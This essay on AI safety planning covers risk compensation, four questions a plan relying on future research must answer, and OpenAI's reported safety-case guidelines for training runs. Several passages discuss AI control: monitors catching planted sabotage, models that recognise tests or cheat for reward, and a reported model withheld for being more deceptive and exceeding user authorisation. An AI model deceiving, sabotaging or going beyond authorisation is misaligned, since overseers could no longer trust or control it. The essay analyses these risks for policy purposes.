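A plan can fail even if the safety advance it depends on arrives, because developers may respond by doing something more dangerous. Robert Trager and colleagues studied this possibility in their work on trade-offs between safety and performance. Better safety technology makes any given system safer, but it also makes riskier choices more attractive. Total risk rises if those choices increase the danger by a larger factor than the technology reduces it.

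Suppose a developer can release one of two systems. The limited system is worth 10 to the developer and has a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. The advanced system is worth 50 and has a 20 percent risk. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 300 in the same units. A new safety technology then halves the risk of both systems.

| | Limited system | Advanced system | What the developer releases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
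| Before the technology | 10 − 3 = 7 | 50 − 60 = −10 | Limited | 1 percent |
| After the technology | 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 | 50 − 30 = 20 | Advanced | 10 percent |

In this example, the risk rises tenfold even though the technology works as promised. The developer switches systems once the technology cuts risks by about 30 percent. After the switch, the overall risk stays above its original level unless the technology cuts risks by a factor of more than 20. A modest advance can therefore be more dangerous than no advance or a very large one.

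The developer gains from switching, but other people may not. If a catastrophe would also mean a loss of 600 for everyone else, the total expected value falls from 1 to −40. A rule that kept the developer on the limited system would make the same technology benefit both the developer and everyone else, because the risk would be 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

Relying on a breakthrough that hasn't happened is worse than having a modest real one. If the developer wrongly believes that the technology has halved the risk, it releases the advanced system and takes on the full 20 percent risk. Believing in a future breakthrough can have a similar effect if the developer makes commitments now that it can't later undo.

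No one knows how strongly real developers would react. The competing labs in Gan's model also speed up when safety research improves, but not by enough to cancel the benefit. How strongly a developer reacts depends on how much it gains from going further and how much of the harm it would bear.

### Why plans need some assumptions

Any research plan has to assume that some of the research will work, which does little harm if everyone can see the assumption. *The Plan* (johnswentworth, 2023), an alignment research agenda posted on LessWrong, makes clear which advance its later steps need. In its "median happy trajectory", researchers first clear up basic confusions about agency and abstraction, well enough to make interpretability work and generalise robustly. They then look inside an AI for a concept that makes a good goal and redirect the AI towards it.

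Ambitious goals also attract people and money. OpenAI used the Superalignment announcement to recruit machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them this was the time to switch. Attracting more people and money can help even if the deadline is unrealistic, because in Cotton-Barratt's model extra effort raises the chance of success regardless of the deadline.

Assuming that safety research will achieve nothing also has drawbacks. A government that planned only for that case would reject an early pause, even though in Gan's scenario the pause does little harm if research is useless and a lot of good if it works. A funder with the same assumption would stop funding the research, which would make progress less likely. Someone who expected no progress in 2024 would have missed the better-than-expected results in practical alignment work.

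Planners can hold research funding and irreversible decisions to different standards. Funding an approach with a 20 percent chance of success can be sensible, because failure wastes only money and time. Releasing a system that is safe only if that approach succeeds is much harder to justify, because the system would have an 80 percent chance of being unsafe.

### Four questions for a plan

A plan can rely on a future advance and still be sound, if its authors can answer four questions:

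- Which advance does the plan need?
- By what date does it need it?
- What evidence would show that the advance is late?
- What will people do then, and who decides?

"Progress in alignment" is too vague an answer to the first question, because almost any published result would count. Researchers can test a more specific answer, such as "a monitor that catches 95 percent of planted sabotage by our strongest model." They should also say how much of the real danger the test covers, since planted sabotage may be easier to detect than real sabotage.

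For the second question, the useful date is the last one on which changing course would still work. If a company expects to build a dangerous model in 30 months and its fallback takes 12 months to prepare, it has to decide by month 18. The end of Gan's takeoff period would be too late to find out whether research has succeeded, because a pause no longer lowers the risk by then.

Intermediate results can show whether research is on schedule. Suppose planners put the chance that it is at 60 percent. They give monitors an 80 percent chance of passing a certain test within a year if research is on schedule and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. If the monitors fail, the chance that research is on schedule drops to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.32), or 27 percent. Planners should choose the test and the response in advance, because a company that has already sold the next model has a strong reason to explain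 away a failure.

### Applying the questions to OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, is a good test because it tries to link evidence to decisions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators and companies already use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.

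Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises tests, set thresholds that block a run, and avoid rewarding models that cheat, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They should also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each manager should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, the run should stop automatically.

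| Question | Superalignment, 2023 | Safety cases for training, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which advance? | A trustworthy automated alignment researcher | Evidence that justifies each run, including monitoring that works on stronger models |
| By what date? | July 2027 | Before each run continues |
| What shows that it is late? | No interim signs | A veto, a crossed threshold or an unanswered alert |
| What happens then? | OpenAI hopes its findings help people plan | The run stops |

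The newer plan answers all four questions for a single training run, but less completely for the longer term. OpenAI describes real safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A rigorous safety case for a frontier model is therefore an advance that nobody has made, and no date is set for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) had already discussed what needed to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. Until then, managers have to approve or veto runs on weaker evidence.

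Monitoring is the other uncertain advance. OpenAI has found that it gets harder as models become more capable, so a threshold that one model passes may stop the next. OpenAI's alert rule, which stops a run only if nobody answers, also covers only part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* describes a September case in which a person acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The rule would not have helped, because someone had answered the alert.

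The guidelines apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company has also withheld a model, GPT‑6.1 Astra, because of bad results. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. A plan therefore has to allow for alignment getting worse from one model to the next, as well as for slow improvement.

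The same post praises the guidelines but questions whether following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. It raises concerns about relying on a list of known risks, and proposes counting a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. It also suggests giving the board and technical staff vetoes so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

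Even good answers to the four questions depend on people who are willing to stop. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that the companies need to look beyond specific rules to their culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi responds that determined people can get around any rule. A veto does little good if managers expect to lose influence by using it, although OpenAI's guidelines include safety in managers' performance reviews to help with this.

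### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project recommends a related method called scenario scrutiny, which means writing out, step by step, what would happen if people adopted a proposal. Its AI 2040 scenario does this for the group's own proposal, Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander says readers can use the result as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres, or weakening safety rules to compete with China, readers can ask whether the proposal describes where everything ends up, and whether that is as good as Plan A.

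The four questions are meant to find a missing condition, but a scenario can also reveal a missing event. Suppose that in March, OpenAI's head of safety vetoes a training run because monitors catch only 80 percent of planted sabotage and the threshold is 95 percent. By June, better monitors catch 88 percent. In July, a competitor releases a stronger model, and customers begin to leave. In September, the monitors still catch 88 percent.

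The writer has to decide who may lower the threshold, how the company pays its bills, and whether the competitor faces the same rule. OpenAI's proposal for common standards is meant to deal with the competitor, but without enforcement the writer would have to assume that the competitor chooses to comply. If monitoring never improves, the company has to stay at its present level of capability indefinitely. Altman and Brockman accept this in principle, since they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A full scenario would have to show the company still holding that position after several years, with investors who had expected something much more powerful.
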